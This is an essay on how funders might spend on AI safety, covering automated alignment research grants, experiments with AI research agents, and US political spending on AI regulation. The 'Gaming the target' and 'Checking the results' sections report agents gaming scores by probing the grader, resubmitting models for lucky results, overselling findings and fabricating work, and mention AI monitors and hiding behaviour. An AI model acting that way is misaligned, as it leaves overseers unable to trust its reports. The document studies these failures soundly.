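A funder who can't find enough people to hire may be able to buy AI labour instead. Training a beginner for a first research job takes at least eight months, but once an AI system can do a research task, a funder can pay for a thousand copies to start the same afternoon. The funder doesn't have to recruit anyone or persuade them to leave a better-paid job, and all the copies improve whenever a better model comes out.

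The ability to buy AI labour is the strongest reason to think that money will matter more as AI improves. AI labour would make it easier to substitute money for people, so the field could spend several billion dollars a year without the value of each dollar falling as steeply. The size of this effect depends on which research tasks AI can do and how much work it still leaves for people.

### A proposal for $100 million grants

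Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gives the most detailed plan for spending money this way in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* (2026). He argues that funders should aim to spend $1–50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years. Higher salaries and faster growth at existing groups would use up some of this. He thinks the obvious way to spend the rest quickly is to pay for automated research on a very large scale.

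Each grant would grow in steps. Before the first step, the funder and the researchers would agree on a "scaling condition", the evidence that would justify a larger grant. By default, this would be a graph of some measure of safety against money spent.

| Step | AI labour and computing | Staff and other costs | What would justify going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | $3 million | $2 million | The graph shows that spending more improves safety |
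| Second grant | $10 million | $4 million | For example, four more points on the graph with little or no levelling off |
| Large grant | $100 million | $8 million | The results still improve, and might justify $1 billion |

A project that met every condition would cost $127 million, and one that failed the first would cost $5 million. Hobbhahn would let companies apply as well as non-profits, as long as they used the money only for the agreed project and published the relevant details. The researchers could then help AI companies adopt the method. He wants funders to announce the programme publicly, because people able to run such projects have other good options and wouldn't guess that anyone would consider such a large request.

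In his example, the pilot lasts a year, though the later steps could follow within months. A year-long pilot that began in December 2026 would end just as AI research became fully automated in Forethought's 2027 scenario. A funder who takes that scenario seriously would need a much shorter pilot or a team that already has results.

Automated auditing is one of Hobbhahn's examples. Petri, an open-source tool, uses AI to simulate long conversations that might lead a model to misbehave. Hobbhahn thinks its scenarios are too unrealistic and too similar to one another. A team could use a pilot grant to turn records of real work into better scenarios, and to build agents that search for failures in parallel. The team could measure safety by the number of distinct, serious failures that human experts confirm.

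Suppose a team finds 20 failures with its first $100,000, another 35 with the next $200,000, and another 95 with the next $700,000. The cost of finding each new failure has risen only from $5,000 to about $7,400, so the funder has good reason to continue. If the team finds only 200 more with the next $9 million, each costs $45,000 to find, and the funder should probably stop until the team has a better method.

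Building tests of how models tend to behave is harder to scale. Hobbhahn suggests making one list of realistic situations and another of ways a model might misbehave, then having agents turn every combination into a test. 500 situations and 40 kinds of misbehaviour would produce 20,000 tests. But no simple number shows whether a test is realistic, so people have to judge. At ten minutes a test, judging them all would take one person about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. People may also have to supply the ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that in experiments where people directed AI agents building new tests, people still played a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas.

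Hobbhahn thinks monitoring AI agents is the most obvious use for these grants. One AI can try to hide bad behaviour while another tries to catch it, so each has a score to improve. Apollo is building a product around this kind of monitoring, so it would be a natural recipient of the grants he wants funders to offer.

### Experiments with a clear score

AI has done best at safety research when a computer can score each attempt. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

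The score shows how much of the gap between the weak teacher and a properly trained strong model a method closes:

(method's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best achievable accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing power, or $22 an hour.

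When the researchers tried one of the agents' better ideas on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the idea badly, but they also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took more care over this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, freely available models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistakes, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one GPU (the type of chip used to train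 AI models), then shared their results and tried again.

The agents had to do well on three to five tests at once, and the researchers kept another test hidden from them. The leading method improved the model's behaviour on the hidden test for all ten problems. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who worked on seven of the ten problems and each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the best AI method closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary.

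This comparison favours the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they worked, while the AI result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents were cheap enough to make that many attempts affordable. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a human researcher $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, although the GPUs cost extra.

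The agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that started from a researcher's proposal. For problems like these, experienced people may therefore contribute more by building good tests than by suggesting solutions.

In the experiment closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving a partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The improved model scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full safety training.

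### Inventing methods and answering open questions

A clear score isn't always enough. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that neither model had seen the published method. Each had a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars.

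Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch allowed for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training, including GPT-6 Astra, scored higher but still didn't match the human method. They had trouble implementing the idea even when they didn't need to come up with it.

AI did even worse when it also had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personalities that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data receives unfamiliar inputs. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credit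 for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

The agent did all the engineering, though most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck. It repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, but both papers got clear rejections. On the first question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It abandoned its more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, it mostly added caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol later attempted one of the two questions and failed in nearly all the same ways.

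Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. But the most important result for a funder may be that a larger budget wouldn't have helped, since both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent even though the researchers had encouraged the agent to use it.

AI has similar trouble in other sciences. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a test in which nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

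Researchers spend much of their day on smaller tasks, and AI is taking over many of these. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, without help, the tasks that the company's researchers give them. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

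The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) points out that some of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. Agents also often need help with longer work. OpenAI reported in September that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Most of the ideas still come from people. Some staff who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation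 with OpenAI's coding agent, but those who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited every idea they named to a person.

Current models would probably do better at open-ended research than the agents that failed at it. Most of those agents ran on models that now have stronger successors, and OpenAI's completion rates doubled in seven months. One researcher at OpenAI had no confidence that people would keep their lead over AI in ideas for long. At present, a funder can buy a lot of engineering and trial and error, but much less judgment about which questions to ask.

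### What $100 million buys

In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI labour a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, so $100 million would buy a year of AI labour for about 167 researchers. It would be enough for at most 17 researchers if each used as much as OpenAI's heaviest tenth, who use at least $23,000 a day.

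Those 167 years of AI use also need 167 people to direct the agents and judge their work. At $350,000 each, the middle of METR's range for base salaries, their salaries would cost another $58 million. If the funder had only $100 million for both AI use and salaries, it could support about 105 researchers. Most of them would have to be experienced people, who are already scarce.

The researchers would also need GPUs for their experiments, which the $2,400 doesn't cover. OpenAI said in its September report that computing power limits research, and that this limit may become more important as AI removes others. In a later survey, the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. These are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they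 suggest that researchers value AI labour highly and don't see it as a replacement for most of their colleagues.

Hobbhahn's largest grant would rely on far fewer people. If all of its $8 million for other costs went on salaries, it would pay for about 23 researchers at $350,000 each. To spend the remaining $100 million in a year, each would have to direct about $17,000 of AI labour and computing every working day, seven times the median for AI use at OpenAI. This is plausible for a system that repeats the same kind of audit thousands of times, but much less plausible for exploratory research, where someone has to read each result before deciding what to try next.

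AI labour is getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of research work fell as fast, work that costs $2,400 today would cost about $185 in a year, and $100 million would buy it for nearly 2,200 researchers instead of 167.

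Spending is unlikely to fall like that, because the estimate is for a fixed level of ability. Researchers usually want the best model available, and they run more agents when prices fall. The median daily bill at OpenAI rose by 62% between September and October. Falling prices help most with routine work that an older model already does well enough, and funders have some reason to wait before buying that work.

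Spending more on a single problem also brings smaller and smaller gains. METR (2026) proposes measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people make more progress than AI for the same money. METR's first example is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If the horizon for a typical safety problem were $50,000, a funder would need to find about 2,000 such problems to spend $100 million well on AI labour.

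### Gaming the target

The main objection in the discussion of Hobbhahn's proposal was that agents might improve their scores without making AI safer. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Hobbhahn accepts that this could happen and would look for measures that are harder to game. If a project's measures all failed, he would treat that as useful evidence and stop the project.

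His stopping rule works only if someone notices the gaming. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the agents could not see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions and see their score. They worked out the answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. In a task about judging whether computer programs were correct, they ran the programs instead of learning from the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

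Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to make cheating harder, and an AI monitor detected it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts. This is encouraging for well-designed tests, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and the researchers note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

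A commenter raised a problem with one of Hobbhahn's measures, the number of seriously "misaligned" concepts that researchers find inside a model. Even a well-behaved model needs a concept of terrible behaviour to recognise it, so a high count might be weak evidence of danger. Counting what models do, as in the auditing example, avoids this problem, but auditors who find 500 failures may still have missed the worst one.

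The same commenter argued that $100 million is a considerable part of the money available for reducing AI risk, so a project of that size that succeeds by its own measure should solve a considerable part of the problem. Someone replied that funders have enough money to make such grants without taking any from existing groups. Another participant agreed about the money but said that grantmakers' time was still limited, so automation grants would compete with ordinary ones for it. Grants this large should take little of that time per dollar, as long as somebody checks the measures carefully at the start.

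### Checking the results

The need for human planning and checking limits the amount of research that money can buy. Suppose a project takes a researcher 20 hours to plan and check and 80 hours to carry out. If AI does the 80 hours of work, the researcher can finish five projects in the time one used to take. Buying more AI can't raise this number, because the researcher has no hours left. In general, if people must still do a share s of the work, each person's output can rise by a factor of at most 1/s. If AI's mistakes are harder to find and the 20 hours become 40, the researcher can finish only two and a half projects in that time instead of five.

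The evidence on how long it takes to check AI agents' work is mixed. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' solutions than they would have needed to think of them. Chen and colleagues made checking easier by having each agent write a short paper on its method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. But both models that Epoch's researchers tested repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then oversold the results in their reports, so the researchers had to check every claim.

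AI could do some of the checking. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, and the agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one. *Aligning Autoresearch* also reports that AI is poor at finding exactly where another agent cheated.

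For the most important questions, checking the work may be harder than doing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced AI has safe goals, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it proves. Automated research would give them far more evidence to judge, with errors that are harder to spot and may be connected in ways nobody notices. People could then conclude that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI had tried to deceive them.

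The risk is greatest in automating the conceptual side of safety research, which Hobbhahn calls "in some sense, the holy grail". He finds current models surprisingly bad at this work and expects many early grants for it to fail. A grant that produces convincing but wrong research could do harm beyond the money wasted by one that fails visibly, and a graph of spending against results wouldn't show the difference.

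### Working outside the AI companies

Outside researchers are usually limited to publicly available models unless a company gives them early access, while company staff have stronger ones. In an internal survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

This disadvantage is serious for only some kinds of work. An outside group could repeat most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, because the researchers published their code and used freely available models, half an hour of GPU time per attempt and agents that cost $4 an hour. But nobody outside Anthropic could have run the experiment on the unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 without the company's permission.

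Computing power will become a bigger obstacle as safety research moves to harder problems. Trying 150 methods for half an hour each on one GPU takes 75 GPU-hours. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an agent works for several days. If each attempt took two days, trying all 150 would take 7,200 GPU-hours, more than twice what Epoch gave each model in its test. The largest models need many GPUs at once, which would multiply the GPU-hours again. Free access to AI models doesn't solve this. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free use of its most advanced ChatGPT models, which will save them money on AI labour but won't provide GPUs for training other models.

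The companies also have far more money. Anthropic spent about $100 million every two days on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. One commenter asked Hobbhahn what an independent group could do that a team inside Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't, since the internal team would have better models, more computing power and plenty of expertise. Companies are already expanding this work. At OpenAI, staff time spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, according to the company's records.

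An outside group can publish its findings, as Hobbhahn's grants would require, and can audit a company's models without depending on that company for income. It can also work on problems that the company has no commercial reason to solve. Grants for reducing flattery or everyday dishonesty might add little, because customers already want companies to fix these faults. Independent audits are better candidates for grants, as are methods that every developer can use.

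Another commenter agreed that the field needed this much money but worried about giving it to separate organisations, each trying to raise its own score. Small groups might get further by working openly with universities, companies and independent researchers. The agents' results provide a little evidence for this. When Chen and colleagues prevented the agents that were working on flattery from reading one another's results, the share of the safety gap those agents closed fell from 23% to 17%, though this compares only one run of each kind.

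### Research that also speeds up AI development

Some of what a funder buys could make AI more capable as well as safer. This is a particular risk with conceptual research, because making models better at it means training them on vague tasks with no clear right answer. Hobbhahn thinks any progress on this could also help companies automate their other research, and he isn't sure how much safety would gain relative to everything else.

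He gives two reasons to try anyway. First, most of the leading companies already plan to use automated research to make superintelligence safe, so somebody will have to do this work. Second, some of the gains should be specific to safety. For example, training a model to write code also makes it better at cybersecurity, but specialised training in cybersecurity improves it further.

He wants recipients of such grants to be more careful about what they publish, and to shut a project down if it helps capabilities more than safety. The request for care is hard to reconcile with his general rule that grant recipients must publish enough for others to copy their methods. Researchers would also have to decide whether to close their own project by comparing effects that nobody yet knows how to measure. A funder could reduce these problems by agreeing with the team before the pilot on what it will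 publish, and by having someone without a stake in the next grant decide whether to stop.

Auditing and monitoring also carry some of this risk, though less. Hobbhahn notes that collecting realistic scenarios for an audit is very similar to building the environments in which companies train their agents. If a company trained its models on the audit's scenarios, the models might become more capable and also learn to pass the audit, which would then no longer show how they behave elsewhere.

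## Spending on politics

A safer way to train AI models does little good if companies don't use it. A law can require every developer to use it, which is the main reason donors cite for spending on politics. But US law restricts which money can be spent on political work, and much of the new wealth from AI companies will probably go into accounts that can't fund campaigns.

### What US law allows

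Most AI safety groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, a charity may do only a little lobbying (asking legislators to support or oppose a particular law) and may not take sides in an election. A charity that breaks these rules can lose its tax exemption.

A group organized under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code can lobby without limit, and it can campaign as long as campaigning isn't its main purpose. Donations to it aren't tax-deductible.

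People can also give directly to candidates. In the 2026 elections the limit was $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. In 2016 it was $2,700 per election, and campaigns had to disclose gifts above $200, according to *Social Media, Money, and Politics* (2017). Super PACs can raise and spend any amount, but they may not give money to a candidate or coordinate their spending with the candidate's campaign.

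| Channel | Limit on gifts | Tax-deductible | Lobbying | Elections | Donors public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | None | Yes | A little | No | Usually not |
| 501(c)(4) group | None | No | Unlimited | Some | Usually not |
| Gift to a candidate | $3,500 per election | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Super PAC | None | No | Not its purpose | Unlimited, if independent | Yes |

Large political networks combine several of these channels. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation of AI, has a main super PAC and separate affiliates to support Democrats and Republicans. It also has a non-profit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

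A private foundation can't fund campaigns because it is a 501(c)(3), and it pays a heavy tax on anything it spends on elections or lobbying. Its donors have already deducted their gifts, so if it funded a candidate, taxpayers would in effect be subsidising the campaign. The same reasoning applies to donor-advised funds. Once an Anthropic employee has put shares into one, the proceeds can fund research on AI policy but not a campaign.

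Political gifts also cost donors more than charitable ones. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to charity can deduct $975,000, because gifts up to 0.5% of income aren't deductible. At the top rate of 35%, this saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs $658,750. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) aren't deductible, so each dollar has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to charity to be equally worthwhile. If an employer adds three dollars to each charitable dollar and nothing to the political one, the political dollar has to do about six times as much good. Capital gains tax changes the calculation for gifts of shares.

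### Research or advocacy

These rules help explain why research has been much easier to fund than lobbying. In 2025 FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, raised more than $30 million, and MATS got nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), spent $310,000 on lobbying that year. Coefficient can legally fund such groups and gave $3 million to one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in 2024. But it has to consider its reputation, especially when a group attacks particular companies.

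Some donors conclude that the next dollar should go to political work. They argue that without laws, companies can ignore any safety method that slows them down or costs money, and that a regulation that delays a dangerous model also gives researchers more time.

Others think that tax status matters little. Some charities that mainly campaign, such as PauseAI, are also short of money, although foundations can legally support them. Large funders may dislike advocacy, or find it hard to tell which lobbyists are good because so much lobbying happens in private. Technical and political work can also only partly replace each other. For example, a law that requires companies to test their AI systems for hidden goals achieves little until somebody has invented a reliable test.

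In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. That comes to $9.6 million, or about $39 million a year at that rate. Supporters of political giving often say the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, over 300 times as much as the Action Fund. The disclosures confirm a large gap, but it is probably smaller than that.

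The $100 million figure seems to rest on a much broader count, in which lobbying firms earned almost $92 million in nine months from clients interested in AI. More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of the year, and many of them don't develop it. Disclosure forms list the subjects a client lobbied on but give only one total, so nobody can separate spending on AI from spending on other subjects, such as child safety or taxes. The $310,000 is also only one group's spending, not the whole safety movement's. Even so, OpenAI alone spent about three times as much in one quarter as the Action Fund did in a year.

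This shortage was already easing in 2026. Public First Action, a non-profit that wants stricter regulation, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions on condition that none of it went on elections, so it can fund lobbying and issue advertisements. Estimates based on the 2025 figures will therefore overstate how much good another political dollar does now.

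### An estimate for one candidate

Eric Neyman, who has written about political donations for several years, published an unusually detailed estimate in October 2025 about Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. Bores was running for Congress in a Manhattan district where the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to win the seat. Neyman (2026), in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, recalls ranking gifts to Bores among the most cost-effective he had ever come across.

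He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and then worked out what a donation would add:

1. Extra votes matter only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly. Neyman expected him to get about 25% of the vote and the favourite, Micah Lasher, about 35%, but with a lot of uncertainty. His simulation gave a 1.45% chance that Bores would lose by less than one percentage point. With about 90,000 voters, that meant a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.
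2. He assumed that each extra vote would cost $300, three times his usual figure for a primary, partly because New York is an expensive place to advertise. On that assumption $300,000 would bring in 1,000 votes, so each percentage point added to Bores's chance of winning would cost about $190,000.
3. Early gifts help a candidate win endorsements and discourage rivals. Neyman counted a dollar given on the day Bores announced his campaign as worth 2.5 later dollars, and a dollar given in the rest of 2025 as worth two. This cut the cost of a percentage point to about $75,000 on the first day and $95,000 afterwards.
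4. If Bores raised more, the industry's super PAC might spend more against him. Neyman thought this would cancel about a tenth of the benefit, which raised the costs to about $85,000 and $105,000.
5. He guessed that having Bores in Congress would lower existential risk by 1 in 5,000, or 0.02 percentage points.

At $85,000 for each percentage point of win probability, a whole seat in Congress would cost $8.5 million. That price is notional because each additional dollar does less. Dividing it by the benefit gives about $4.3 million for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk, or $5.3 million for gifts made later in 2025. One reader had seen $100 million suggested as the most a donor should pay for that much risk reduction. Neyman thought that spending $8.5 million on training would produce about ten careers in AI governance, and that ten typical careers would do less good than having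 Bores in Congress.

The estimate depends heavily on two guesses. Neyman said he had no good source for the cost per vote he usually assumes, and nobody can measure how much one representative changes the risk from AI. If a vote cost $1,000 and Bores's effect were a tenth as large as estimated, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost about $140 million, which is worse than the reader's threshold.

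Even if Neyman was right, the opportunity was small. A donor could give at most $7,000, so raising $1 million took at least 143 people. Those who gave the maximum would get half back if Bores lost the primary. Anyone who wanted to spend millions had to use a super PAC. Neyman thought early gifts to the campaign were about four times as effective as super PAC spending, because a super PAC can't coordinate with the candidate and its money doesn't impress potential endorsers in the same way.

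### What happened in the primary

In November 2025 Leading the Future named Bores as its main target. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that he was far from leading the race at the time and that the attack helped his campaign. By late April Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million on advertisements against him, and by the end it had spent $8 million. Neyman had expected it to spend about $2 million if donations to Bores drew it into the race.

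Public First spent $15 million on Bores's side, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) puts the total from all pro-regulation groups at $19 million.

Bores lost in June, with 35% to Lasher's 39% when the Associated Press called the race (Jewish Insider, *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race*, 2026). Lasher had worked for both the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the governor, Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York City, spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Outside spending on the two sides was almost equal, at about $19 million for Bores and $18 million for Lasher or against Bores.

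The defeat doesn't refute Neyman's estimate, since he had put the chance of defeat at 80% and Bores did ten points better than Neyman expected. But the race shows that his estimated cost per vote can't hold for very large sums. At $300 a vote, $19 million would have bought more than 60,000 votes out of an expected 90,000. Donating to Bores on the first day may have been a bargain, but paying for the last few million dollars of advertising almost certainly wasn't.

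The contest also hurt the winning side's fundraising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. The $25 million is more than pro-regulation groups spent on the race, though none of them could have relied on him backing out.

### The 2026 midterms

In the 2026 elections, the pro-safety group Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and the industry group Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives lower totals of $44.4 million for all pro-safety and populist groups and $27.9 million for the industry, based on federal records of independent campaign spending up to 6 November. On either count, the pro-safety side spent more. Both sides spent much less than Elon Musk, who put in over $445 million.

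Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First, with 41 of its 48 candidates winning compared with 10 of 17, but many of its candidates had safe seats. Gage reports that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent $4.8 million.

A group can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

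Public First's results show that money had little to do with who won. Four of the Democrats it backed won seats, including those who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California, while most of its Republicans lost. The same network funded both groups, so its spending can't explain the difference. The Democrats' national victory can explain it, since they took more than 40 House seats from Republicans.

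Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two populist groups that want to make AI money "politically toxic", opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, because most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Republicans did badly everywhere.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the issue decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates took up the subject on their own. According to ynet, no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election. Donors may have helped some of these candidates, but they were following public opinion more than creating it.

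The general election was also a poor test because the AI networks mostly stayed out of it. Sledge calculated from federal records that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's primary.

### Evidence from experiments

Election results can't show what campaign money does, because donors choose whom to support. Experiments avoid this problem by randomizing which voters a campaign contacts. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 experiments on visits, calls, post and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day changed some minds, but the effect faded before people voted.

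The effects of television advertising don't seem to last any longer. In 2006 the Texas governor's re-election campaign let researchers randomise when and where it ran about $2 million of television and radio advertising. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but only briefly.

Money probably does more in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Neyman guessed that an extra vote in a close general election costs about $2,500 in television advertising, over eight times his figure for Bores's primary. Leading the Future also thought its money did more in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and influence their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

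Donations can also buy meetings. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO, a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but CREDO mentioned this only to a randomly chosen group of offices. It described the members to the other offices only as constituents.

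Only 2.4% of the offices told that constituents wanted to meet offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5% of those told that donors did. Senior officials overall were three to four times as likely to be available to donors. None of these people were famous or very rich, so Scholars Strategy Network suggests that large donors may find it much easier still to get a meeting.

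The difference is large, but only about 11 offices in the experiment offered a meeting at the highest level. The study measured meetings rather than votes in Congress, and it can't show why donors did better. Officials may have hoped for more money or expected donors to be better informed or more likely to vote, as ThinkProgress reported from an interview with Kalla and Broockman.

A politician who takes a group's money, or benefits from its spending, may still oppose what its funders want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed the kind of state AI regulation its funders oppose.

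Money is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. A bill in Congress has to get through both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then survive a possible veto, so opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. This mostly helps the AI industry, but safety groups can use it too when the industry wants a law passed, such as one overriding state rules on AI.

### How political spending can backfire

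In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht makes the fullest case against the current approach. He objects that a handful of organisations with similar ideas receive nearly all the money, which makes them easy to identify and attack. An opponent can then cancel out a large campaign for much less than it cost. He thinks this is roughly what happened to Bores. He does not, however, want donors to stay out of politics.

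Politicians may also avoid the subject. Leicht says congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take positions on AI, because doing so can attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. A donor who wants more legislators to think about AI safety could therefore reduce the number who do.

Political spending by wealthy outsiders can itself become a campaign issue. In 2022 a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, spent over $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a candidate in Oregon with links to effective altruism. Many voters and local politicians resented the money, and Flynn lost the primary. The new pro-safety money has a similar weakness because much of it comes from an AI company and its staff, and candidates are winning votes by attacking AI billionaires.

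Leicht's most serious example concerns a compromise bill that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed in 2026. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and given the government's testing centre more money, in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation responded with advertisements against Trahan. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children, and none discussed what the bill would do for safety.

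The group's allies include trade unions and child-safety campaigners, who would never accept the loss of state laws in return for rules on advanced AI. Such a broad alliance is very good at blocking bills but struggles to agree on one. Leicht admits that this bill would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that the next politician with an unusual idea for making AI safer will remember what happened to Trahan.

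The election has made the decision to wait look better. Hashim expected a stronger bill to pass in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing and approval for the most powerful models and less interference with state laws. If that happens, the campaigners will have been right to wait. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that a presidential veto, the 60-vote rule and disagreements among Democrats could still block most proposals until after the 2028 election. If they do, and transformative AI arrives soon, a weaker law in 2026 might have done more good than a stronger one that comes too late.

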